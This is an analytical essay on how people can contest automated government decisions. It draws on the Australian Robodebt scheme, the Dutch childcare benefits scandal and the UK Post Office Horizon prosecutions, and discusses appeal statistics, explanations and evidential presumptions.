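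*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually cautious.

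These studies mostly concern people making an initial decision. Someone reviewing a complaint has an advantage, because the claimant has pointed to a possible mistake. The Allegheny result suggests that giving the reviewer evidence other than the score also helps.

The order in which reviewers see the evidence may also matter. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI system's advice, for example by having them decide before they saw it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did, although participants liked them less. An agency could apply this by showing reviewers the payslips before the score.

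*Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) notes that human reviewers may also add new biases, and that people may lack the information they need to ask for a review at all. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), a research review, cites the argument that having a human in the process is not enough unless the person affected can exchange arguments with the reviewer. If a reviewer explains why two payslip entries look genuine, the claimant can reply that she was paid only once, but she can't correct the misunderstanding if the reviewer merely writes "decision confirmed".

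### Why reversal rates mislead

The share of appeals that succeed is not very informative by itself, though organisations and their critics both cite it. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 people, 10,000 of them wrongly, and only wrongly refused people win appeals.

| | Few people appeal | Many people appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,500 | 8,000 |
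| Reversal rate | 75% | 40% |
| Errors left standing | 8,500 | 2,000 |

In the left-hand column, only 10% of refusals were wrong and the appeal system corrected 15% of those, yet the reversal rate was 75%. In the right-hand column, the system corrected 80% of the errors with a much lower reversal rate. A high reversal rate therefore doesn't show that most refusals were wrong or that most errors were corrected, and using it to compare these two appeal routes would favor the worse one.

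Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, looks similar to the left-hand column. According to the health research organisation KFF, insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. That is about 306,000 reversals, or just under 10% of all denials. The figures cover both human and automated decisions.

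Insurers' error rate across all requests can't be inferred from the four-fifths of appeals that succeeded, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and doctors often send extra documents when they do. A 2022 review by the US health department's inspector general found that 13% of the denied requests for advance approval in a sample from June 2019 met Medicare's coverage rules. The two figures can't be combined to show what share of errors appeals correct, because they cover different years and a reversal based on new documents doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong on the evidence then available.

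When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. Patients who would have given up after the first rejection therefore still get a second review.

UK benefit claimants have to take the second step, an appeal to a tribunal, themselves. The figures for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, suggest that this matters. In recent years the Department for Work and Pensions has changed roughly a quarter of the decisions it reconsidered, while tribunals have found for the claimant in roughly two-thirds of the cases they heard. Fewer than one initial decision in ten leads to a tribunal appeal.

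The gap between the two rates doesn't prove that the department's reviewers are biased, because the tribunal hears a different set of cases and often reverses a decision because the claimant gave convincing evidence in person. But the department also changes many decisions after a claimant has lodged an appeal and before the hearing. The prospect of an independent ruling apparently leads it to concede cases it had already reconsidered. Officials normally make these decisions, but a department that used software to make them would have the same incentives.

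The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since 2024, and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Internal complaints produce far more corrections, even though the platform is judging itself, because they are quick and users can file them where they received the decision.

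The dispute bodies' results also depend on whether platforms cooperate. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified in Ireland, ruled against the platform in more than three-quarters of the roughly 1,500 decisions in its first report. Many of these were default rulings, which it issued because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. A default ruling counts the missing record against the platform that holds it, but it does not establish whether the original restriction was right, and the platform can still ignore it.

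### What a layperson needs to know

One of many reasons few people appeal is that they can't tell whether they have grounds. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* examines whether counterfactual explanations, a popular kind, would help. These explanations state how different inputs would have changed the result, for example "you would have kept your benefit if your recorded income had been £200 lower".

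Such a statement is useful for what the paper calls *recourse*, or getting a better decision next time. The claimant could work fewer hours and reapply, for example. But recourse assumes that the original decision was right. To contest that decision, she needs evidence of a mistake, and the organisation that holds the evidence may not want her to find it.

One of the three kinds of mistake the paper considers is reliance on a forbidden or irrelevant factor. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled jobs after poor results on personality tests. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he also needed to show that his condition had affected the result and was irrelevant to the work. An employer could instead have told him, just as truthfully, that more experience would have got him an interview. Any refusal has many true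 counterfactuals, and an organisation can choose one that reveals nothing embarrassing.

Checking every combination of characteristics quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a Black woman would still have been rejected if she had been white or if she had been a man, but not if she had been a white man. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. With one alternative for each characteristic, three characteristics give 7 combinations to test (2³ − 1), and ten give 1,023.

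A second kind of mistake occurs when an accurate model is wrong about an unusual person. In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case leaves him with too much iron. Only someone who knows how diet, iron and his condition are connected could spot the mistake from the explanation "you would not be high risk if you ate meat."

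The remaining kind is wrong data, which is the benefit claimant's problem. In the paper's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would expose the error if it mentioned the correct ratio, but it might not. The paper recommends the simpler solution of showing people the data on file and asking whether it is correct. If the agency had sent the claimant a list of her payslips before it stopped payment, she could have found the duplicate without any explanation of the model.

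For the other mistakes, the paper proposes letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a caseworker who knows the system and the law. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a different test result, perhaps at a caseworker's suggestion. Without the limit, somebody could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Caseworkers cost money, and people who learn how a model works may manipulate it.

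This is a philosophical argument, and nobody has tested the proposal on people with real disputes. The argument also assumes a fully automated decision. If an official had weighed the score with other evidence, the person would also need to know how the official used it.

How much a layperson has to know also depends on the rest of the route. The paper distinguishes the evidence needed to *trigger* a review from the evidence needed to *overturn* the decision, and asks only for the first. Under a trigger standard, the claimant could point out that her recorded income looks too high and leave the reviewer to find out why. If she had to meet the overturn standard on her own, she would need the payslip entries, the scoring rule and probably an expert. A reviewer who has the record and a duty to investigate can make up for much of what she doesn't know.

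## Robodebt: when individual reversals do not stop the system

Australians could challenge debts the government raised under the Robodebt scheme through tribunal merits review, the most enforceable of the usual routes. The tribunal rejected the calculation behind hundreds of those debts, but the government kept raising debts the same way for more than two and a half years after a tribunal member ruled the method unlawful.

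Robodebt, which began in 2015, was an automated programme for recovering overpaid social security benefits. Two departments shared responsibility for it, and "the department" below means either or both. In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) puts the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) cites the 2023 report of the public inquiry into the scheme and gives a higher number of people, 526,000, with 794,000 debts.

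### How averaging created a debt

Many Australians who receive benefits while working casually or part-time must report their earnings every fortnight, because those earnings may affect the amount they receive. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who led the federal tribunal, describes how Robodebt's software checked these reports. The software took the income an employer had reported to the tax office for a longer period, divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was high enough to suggest an overpayment, the person had to explain the difference.

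Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefit. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is $700 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200.

| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight worked | $2,000 | $1,000 |
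| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Income for the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight on benefit | $700 | $300 |
| Benefit paid in each of those fortnights | $700 | $700 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

She owes nothing, but averaging makes it look as if she received $400 too much 13 times. The department also added a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring her bill to $5,720.

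Her income for the year is correct, so comparing the total with her tax record would not expose the mistake. Re-running the software wouldn't either, because it would follow the same method and produce $5,200 again. The list of fortnightly figures could expose it, because anyone who saw $1,000 entered 26 times could ask how she had earned that amount in fortnights when she had no job.

Peter Whiteford, who examined the method for the inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year, which many benefit recipients don't have. It is especially likely to misstate students' earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

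### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, the department also compared its records with the tax office's, but compliance officers examined the most suspicious files by hand and often asked the person and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, the department gave the person an income figure and left them to disprove it. If they didn't reply, or the department found their explanation unsatisfactory, it raised a debt. It could then take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

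If the worker in the example still had all 13 payslips, they would add up to $26,000 and show that she earned nothing in the fortnights she was on benefit. But she might have to find payslips from many years earlier. A 2016 Act had removed an effective six-year limit on recovering such debts, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended restoring it. The department had legal powers to get the information from her employer but had stopped using them.

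The law did not allow the department to shift the work in this way. The department could use averaging to establish someone's fortnightly income only as a last resort, in very rare circumstances, so in most cases it had no adequate evidence of a debt for the person to answer.

Before reaching a tribunal, people had to go through two internal reviews, one of which the department required even though the legislation did not. They also needed a formal decision to appeal against, and Carney describes a deliberate practice of refusing to make one, or delaying it when people pressed. As in *Pintarich*, the tax case about a computer-generated letter, a person could receive a demand for money without a legal "decision" to challenge.

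Carney calculated that only about one debt in 2,000 reached external review. The cases were hard to count because the department had not marked which debts relied on averaging, so staff had to inspect files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings. They couldn't feasibly do the same for internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people lost at that stage and gave up.

### What the tribunal decided and the department did

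The first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal heard these cases in private, usually with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions. According to Kyrou, it made 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for using averaging as evidence of income or debt. In around 114 others, it accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. Carney counts about 210 rulings that the scheme was unlawful, apparently a narrower category.

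As a tribunal member, Carney made one of those rulings in March 2017. He sent the department questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not consider whether averaging was lawful. He set its decision aside because averaged income was not sufficient evidence of an overpayment and could not create a debt in law.

The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge this ruling, but the department kept using averaging and, despite its duties as a litigant, didn't tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. It didn't appeal against any other adverse first-tier decision either. It justified continuing to use averaging by saying that not every tribunal member had rejected the method.

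An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018, an internal recommendation against one appeal warned that appealing would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the lack of appeals had "shielded" the Department of Social Services from bad publicity.

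Each person who won therefore had only their debt set aside, and the next person had to make the argument again. The tribunal could not keep up by deciding cases one at a time. Robodebt could produce 20,000 debts a week, about as many as staff had calculated by hand in a year. At that rate, it would raise as many debts in four hours as the tribunal questioned in the six years Kyrou covers.

### The court cases that ended it

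The successful challenge was in the Federal Court, which found in *Amato v Commonwealth* on 27 November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The department's decision was legally irrational because averaging had given it no real evidence of the debt. Claimants had begun a class action eight days earlier. The department stopped relying on averaging alone that month, and the government reduced debts to zero in 2020, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

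The court's reasoning was much the same as Carney's in 2017, but its ruling was public and the government could not treat it as one tribunal member's opinion. Judicial review usually does less for an individual than merits review, but in Robodebt it did far more for the other people affected. The government had kept the scheme's detailed workings secret, but the claimants' lawyers won without them because they needed to know that the department had relied on averaging, not how the software did it.

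In June 2021, a judge approved the first class action settlement, which provided about $112 million. The government also agreed not to recover invalid debts from some class members, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, including many that the claimants' lawyers had never seen.

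These documents described how the government had adopted the scheme. In late 2014, the Department of Social Services' own lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would need to change. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that the way of calculating overpayments would stay the same. The inquiry found that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison rejects this finding.

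None of this would have appeared in a claimant's file. It belongs to the stage Cobbe and colleagues call commissioning, and it greatly strengthened the claimants' case. In September 2024, two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both.

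The government settled after mediation in July 2025, so no court decided whether officials had committed misfeasance. When Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026, he said that the case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme's problems were apparent. The government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million on top of the original $112 million. Up to $475 million of that is for compensation, and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

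People who repaid any part of an unlawful debt can generally choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without providing evidence, or ask for an individual assessment, which could award more. The settlement excludes people who received a Robodebt notice and supplied income information that the department then used to calculate a debt. Five people objected to this, but Beach considered it fair because the department never raised an unlawful debt against the excluded group. The administrator expects to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028.

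Without new legislation, the income test might have counted the compensation and reduced some recipients' benefits. The *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* passed the Senate on 17 September, a week after its introduction, according to OPAX's bill-tracking page of the same name (2026). The bill is meant to protect the payments from benefit income tests and government recovery schemes. An income tax exemption is due to follow by mid-2027, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

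The total cost to the government is often put at more than $2.4 billion, compared with the $1.7 billion that the wider package of measures was supposed to save over five years. But about $1.75 billion of that cost was money the government refunded or wrote off because it had no lawful claim to it.

### Three missing links

Binding review was available throughout Robodebt, but three things were missing that could have led from individual rulings to a correction of the system. Parliament tried to supply them in the *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024*, which replaced the old tribunal.

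| What was missing | What happened under Robodebt | What the 2024 Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | First-tier rulings stayed private | The tribunal must publish decisions its president considers significant for the law or for government policy |
| A duty to apply a ruling to like cases | The department treated each loss as a single case | Most tribunal members must consider a senior panel's guidance decisions in similar cases |
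| Someone charged with spotting the pattern | The Administrative Review Council, which could have investigated, had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget | The tribunal's leaders must identify systemic issues and report them to ministers, agencies and a revived council |

Publication would have helped claimants who didn't know that others had already won, but it might not have stopped the scheme by itself. Carney writes that by March 2018 every interested Australian knew that some crude form of automation was behind the disputed debts, and the department continued the scheme for another 20 months.

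The duty to apply rulings to like cases was weak. The head of the department was legally required to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but the inquiry found that officials had not passed on the adverse ones. The official who ran internal reviews had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She argued that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions a year. That is a reasonable defence for one official, but the department could have marked the cases that involved averaging and counted how often it lost.

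The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside watchdog that investigates complaints about the federal government, had strong powers but didn't use them. It left its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. The inquiry also found that deception involving the Department of Social Services influenced one of those reports.

### Would the new tribunal have stopped it?

Kyrou is confident that the 2024 law would have been enough. In his account, a senior member would have noticed Carney's ruling in March 2017 and alerted the president, who would have sent the next similar case to the new Guidance and Appeals Panel. The department would have had to attend, the panel would have published its decision, and other members would have had to take it into account. Kyrou thinks that an agency that didn't appeal to the Federal Court would in effect have had to comply in future cases, though he accepts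 that the department could have found a way to avoid a panel decision.

Carney agrees that the new law is a considerable improvement but doubts it is enough. The tribunal can detect a pattern only in the cases it receives. Agencies referred to the council have three months to report what they have done, but the law does not guarantee that they will meet the deadline or correct the problem. The tribunal finalised 4,358 social security cases in its first eight and a half months and had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July 2025, although most of the finalised cases probably raised no new point of law.

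The first systemic issue the tribunal referred also shows that correcting a system doesn't necessarily mean reversing its decisions. The issue was income apportionment, a method of spreading the income on a single payslip across the benefit fortnights the payslip overlapped. After an adverse tribunal ruling in 2024, the department suspended recovery of the affected debts. The tribunal referred the issue to the council, which declined to hold an inquiry.

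Parliament then passed legislation that validated apportionment for benefits from July 1991 to December 2020 and expanded the government's power to waive debts (Parliament of Australia, *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025*, 2025). The Act expressly does not validate Robodebt averaging (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The tribunal had found the pattern quickly, but the government responded largely by making the past apportionment calculations lawful.

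In another case, the tribunal missed the pattern. From April 2022, software that cancelled or suspended unemployment payments did not follow the legislation. The responsible department eventually paused the cancellations itself, and in December 2025 it promised that public servants would always be involved in these sanctions.

Carney's most worrying test is a hypothetical scheme that repeats Robodebt's faults but is lawful. A court ended Robodebt because averaging broke the law. If Parliament had authorised averaging, the worker in the example would still have received a bill for money she was never overpaid, but *Amato* would not have helped her. He doubts such a scheme would have ended under the old law without a change of government. Even under the new law, any correction would depend on ministers and officials who may want to keep the savings. He therefore proposes, among other remedies,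 an independent body that can monitor and enforce standards across a whole system.

### The unfinished framework

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. It said people should have a clear path to review, departments should explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit these systems.

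The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations by its own count, some only in principle. It rejected a further proposal to repeal the freedom of information exemption for Cabinet documents. A future claimant might therefore be unable to obtain a document like the one that misled Cabinet about Robodebt.

The government consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025 and promised again in July 2026 to develop one, but it has still not produced the legislation. A spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said the department was continuing to consult so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable", according to *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), a summary of press coverage on independent MP Kate Chaney's website.

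This argument has some merit, because it is hard to define which automated steps people should be able to appeal. Carney would include a tool that assigns jobseekers to different employment services, since the assignment affects whether they can meet the conditions for their payments. He would exclude one that only selects files for a fraud investigator to open. Covering every calculation could overwhelm the tribunal, but covering only final decisions would preserve the gap that the department exploited during Robodebt. Still, the government had already raised this problem in its own consultation paper two years ago.

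Kate Chaney MP introduced a private member's bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), on 7 September 2026. Its main elements are transparency about where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review. The bill would also create a public register under the Ombudsman. At least 23 agencies use automated decision-making, but only four disclosed this explicitly on their websites. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards.

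A register would help outsiders spot a pattern. In a scheme as large as Robodebt, faster review would help few of the people affected unless the agency also had to reopen similar cases.

A narrower disclosure rule is due to start on 10 December 2026. Under an amendment to the Privacy Act, organisations will have to state in their privacy policies when computer programs use personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people, but they won't have to explain how the programs work.

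### Tools that staff cannot override

The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that, for most of a year, an automated tool made the final decisions on Australians' aged care support packages. Chaney told Parliament that staff could not override results they believed were wrong, and that some people had lost support while their health was getting worse. After complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and pressure from the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only to "clearly incorrect" results. This account comes from people campaigning to change the system, and it doesn't establish how often the tool was wrong.

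There is a reasonable case for limiting overrides, because two assessors might give different amounts to people with the same needs. Chaney herself accepts that automation can apply routine rules faster and more consistently than people can. But a tool can also be consistently wrong, and if assessors can override it and must record why, an agency can count the overrides and look for a common cause. Banning overrides stops assessors from correcting individual decisions and leaves the agency without evidence of a pattern.

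The "clearly incorrect" test keeps only part of that benefit. It should help someone whose result is absurd, but it may not help someone whom an experienced assessor would place one funding level higher, because the lower level might be wrong without being clearly wrong. The same limit would weaken a later review if the reviewer could only check that staff had entered the answers correctly and had to accept the tool's result.

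A similar argument has begun over the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. Chaney says the government is introducing automated tools to determine who is eligible and then how much support they receive. Monique Ryan, the independent MP who seconded her bill, objects that averages are a poor guide to health and disability because people's circumstances vary so much.

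The government describes its aims more narrowly. Its explanatory memorandum for the 2026 NDIS amendments, which Carney quotes, refers to automating "specific administrative actions" while preserving the role of a human official and people's rights to review. Notices must also tell people when a computer program made the decision. Carney finds these intentions promising, but he thinks the notices will help only if people with very different levels of literacy and English can understand and act on them. The official's role will depend on whether they can reject the tool's result, a power that aged care staff lacked.

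## Correcting decisions when no usable record exists

The Robodebt claimants won without learning how the software worked, and the Australian government then cancelled or refunded debts in bulk without reconstructing each one. This suggests that accountability may not require a reconstructable record of each decision. That argument depends on three substitutes for the record: a fresh decision, a presumption against a decider who can't produce a record, and relief for everyone a faulty system may have harmed. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the British Post Office Horizon scandal show how well these substitutes work.

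### Three substitutes

If the benefit claimant's entitlement depends on her income, a tribunal can decide her case afresh from her bank statements, even if the agency has no usable record. If the statements are also missing, the tribunal can presume that she was entitled to the payment unless the agency proves otherwise. The court in *Banks* did something similar when it excluded drug test results because the laboratory had thrown away the samples. The presumption is fair to a person who never controlled the evidence, and it gives the agency a reason to keep good records without a legislature having to specify their contents. But a presumption that works by making agencies keep records is more a way of getting records than of correcting decisions without them. If the agency never improves its records, the tribunal will keep awarding payments without knowing whether people qualify.

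Blanket relief suits cases in which thousands of decisions share a cause. Suppose a faulty program stopped payments to 10,000 people, wrongly in 8,000 cases, and each person wronged should get €5,000. Checking a case costs €1,500. Paying everyone wastes €10 million on the other 2,000 people, while checking every case costs €15 million and may take years. Paying everyone is cheaper whenever the share of people with no valid claim is smaller than the cost of a check divided by the payment. Here that share is 20%, below the threshold of 30%.

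### All or nothing in the Netherlands

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority settles the final amount after the year ends. Cofone's *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* reports that the authority spent most of the 2010s using a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. The civil servants who reviewed flagged claims received no explanation of the scores. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

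Parents could object and then go to court, but before 2019 they usually lost, largely because of how the courts read the law. Suppose a year's childcare cost €10,000, of which the state should have paid €8,000, and the parent could prove payments of only €9,500. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the authority's view that such a parent was entitled to no benefit for that year and had to repay all €8,000. On 23 October 2019 it reversed its position and allowed a proportionate benefit, so the parent would keep €7,600 and repay €400.

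A better record of the original decision would not have helped this parent before 2019, because nobody disputed the figures. A fresh decision would not have helped either, because a reviewer applying the same rule would have reached the same result.

Poor files did harm other parents. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to some 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency they all used. It often didn't tell parents which documents it thought were missing, and it didn't give the courts everything it held about its fraud investigations. A judge might therefore see that one parent's paperwork was incomplete, but not that officials had treated a whole group as suspects. Officials also blacked out many pages of the files that parents obtained in late 2019.

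### The letters nobody could find

In December 2020 the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, however small the original loss. A fuller individual assessment could later increase the amount.

Officials still had to decide who was a victim. The authority had cut many parents' benefit because they had supposedly not answered its requests for information. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the junior minister responsible, officials looked for a copy of the request, but their systems held copies only from 2017 onwards. If they found none and the parent said that no letter had arrived, they accepted the parent's account. This presumption against an authority without a record had broad support in parliament.

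The record turned out to exist, at least in part. In the summer of 2024, the officials running the compensation scheme received a specific tip about a database that logged these letters and the replies. The government's audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, later looked up 130 compensated parents in it (*Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties*, 2026). It found a log entry for the first letter in all 130 cases, and for a reminder in the 129 cases where one was relevant. The database's totals also nearly matched those in a separate register of letters ready for posting, kept by different staff. The auditors saw no reason to doubt the entries.

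The log gives the date of a letter but not its text, and an entry can't prove that a parent received the letter. Nobody can now establish how the authority controlled access to the database between 2007 and 2019, because the relevant records have passed their retention date.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 parents who received compensation were not victims (summarised in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The sources said that ministers responsible for the scheme had known about the log and blocked its use. The ministry told parliament that before 2024 it had received warnings that the policy was too generous, including one about a record of letters from a particular period. It said it had received no concrete sign of a reliable log.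 It didn't explicitly deny NRC's figure, but said nobody could know the number without reassessing every file.

The ministry has good reason for this caution, because once officials had recognised a parent as a victim over a missing letter, they didn't look for other grounds. A parent who did receive the letter may still have suffered from the all-or-nothing rule or a false accusation of fraud. The scheme had compensated 124 of the 130 parents in the audit because officials couldn't show that the authority had asked for information properly. According to the log, 10 of those 124 had sent information in. If the authority cut their benefit for not answering, they may have been victims for a different reason.

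If NRC's figure is right, the government paid at least €600 million to people with no valid claim, or about €13,600 for each of the 44,000 parents. Looking up a parent in a database would have cost far less, even with a follow-up interview. The presumption was reasonable while officials believed the records were incomplete, but they should have tested that belief much earlier. According to answers to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, the authority sent an average of about 193,000 of these letters a year between 2007 and 2018, so some trace of them was likely to survive.

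The government does not plan to reclaim the money or work out how much it paid wrongly, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). It will use the log when parents object to their assessments but won't reopen past awards. Leaving the awards in place is defensible, because reclaiming €30,000 from thousands of families years later would risk repeating the original harm. The article also reports that the mistaken awards delayed help for real victims.

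### Why a flat payment was not enough

The government had finished the individual assessments by March 2026, but about 19,000 parents had also applied for compensation for further losses, such as a lost job or home. It had settled about 3,300 of those claims.

Most parents now use one of two routes that pay a standard amount for each harmful event. They have to show that the event is plausible, but not prove it. A parent who thinks the standard amounts are too low can turn down the offer and ask for an individual calculation, but that may produce less money, and the parent can't then go back to the offer. The choice will probably be hardest for parents who have the most to gain from an individual calculation because their losses are unusual, but who have few surviving documents to support one.

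The government is also less generous where it is doubtful that the benefit decision caused the loss. If a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years, officials will not assume that this caused later losses unless the parent meets one of three conditions, such as having an income at or below the subsistence level. Otherwise, the parent has to explain why a small repayment had such serious effects. A standard payment was enough to acknowledge that the state had treated people badly, but deciding on larger sums has again meant asking what happened to each family.

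The government aims to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. The foundation that runs one of the two routes settles about 300 claims a month but needs to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The target is under pressure partly because of objections to the individual assessments, according to a government letter of 12 October (1848.nl, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 2026).

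Compensation also doesn't explain to families why things happened. EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026) reports that courts removed thousands of children from families caught up in the scandal, and that those children still don't know the exact grounds. About 300 of them asked parliament in the autumn to have their files reassessed. The compensation scheme gives victims' children a fixed sum, but a court in The Hague has now held the state liable for the harm one parent's children suffered. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have asked the government about the ruling, which the court published on 25 November.

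Parliament's inquiry worked with incomplete evidence. A tax official knew by 2022 about a "data vault" holding tens of millions of documents on the scandal. The documents should have gone to the inquiry, which finished in 2024, but ministers told parliament about them only in April 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* (2026). The government says nobody withheld them deliberately.

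### A presumption that favoured the software

In Britain, the Post Office benefited from gaps in the records it held. Its accounting system, Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, often indicated that a branch had less money than it should. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, had to make up such shortfalls, and the Post Office itself prosecuted many of them. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years.

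Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could rely on its output. Computer Weekly recounts that Parliament removed this requirement on the Law Commission's recommendation. From 2000, criminal courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't.

In a typical case, the prosecution produced Horizon figures that showed a shortfall, and the court presumed that they were right. The defendant then had to show that the software might have malfunctioned. According to EWI, the professional body for expert witnesses, the burden shifts to the party relying on the evidence only after the defendant has shown this. A subpostmaster could say that the figures made no sense, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held almost everything that could show why.

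The Post Office and Fujitsu disclosed very little of their evidence about errors in Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system. Defendants did not see Fujitsu's log of known errors. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for detailed records of a branch's transactions, but in many prosecutions it didn't obtain them. It also denied for years that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more data before her trial in 2010. Days before the trial began, the Post Office's criminal lawyers received a report on a bug that could put branch accounts out of balance, but they didn't give it to her lawyers. A jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

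If courts had applied the opposite presumption, the Post Office would have had to obtain the transaction records or drop many of its cases. Horizon is therefore good evidence that a presumption can protect people without access to records, if it counts against the party that controls those records.

### Quashing convictions by Act of Parliament

A group of 555 subpostmasters obtained the error log through a civil claim. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with the software. It upheld the other three because those prosecutions hadn't depended on Horizon data. But reviewing convictions one at a time was slow, and by early 2024 the courts had overturned only about 100.

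The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed most of the rest on 24 May 2024 without anyone having to examine the individual cases. It applies to a conviction in England, Wales or Northern Ireland if:

- the alleged offence took place between 23 September 1996 and 31 December 2018;
- it was theft, fraud, false accounting or a related offence;
- the person was running or working in a Post Office business, and the alleged offence was connected with that work;
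- the branch was using Horizon at the time.

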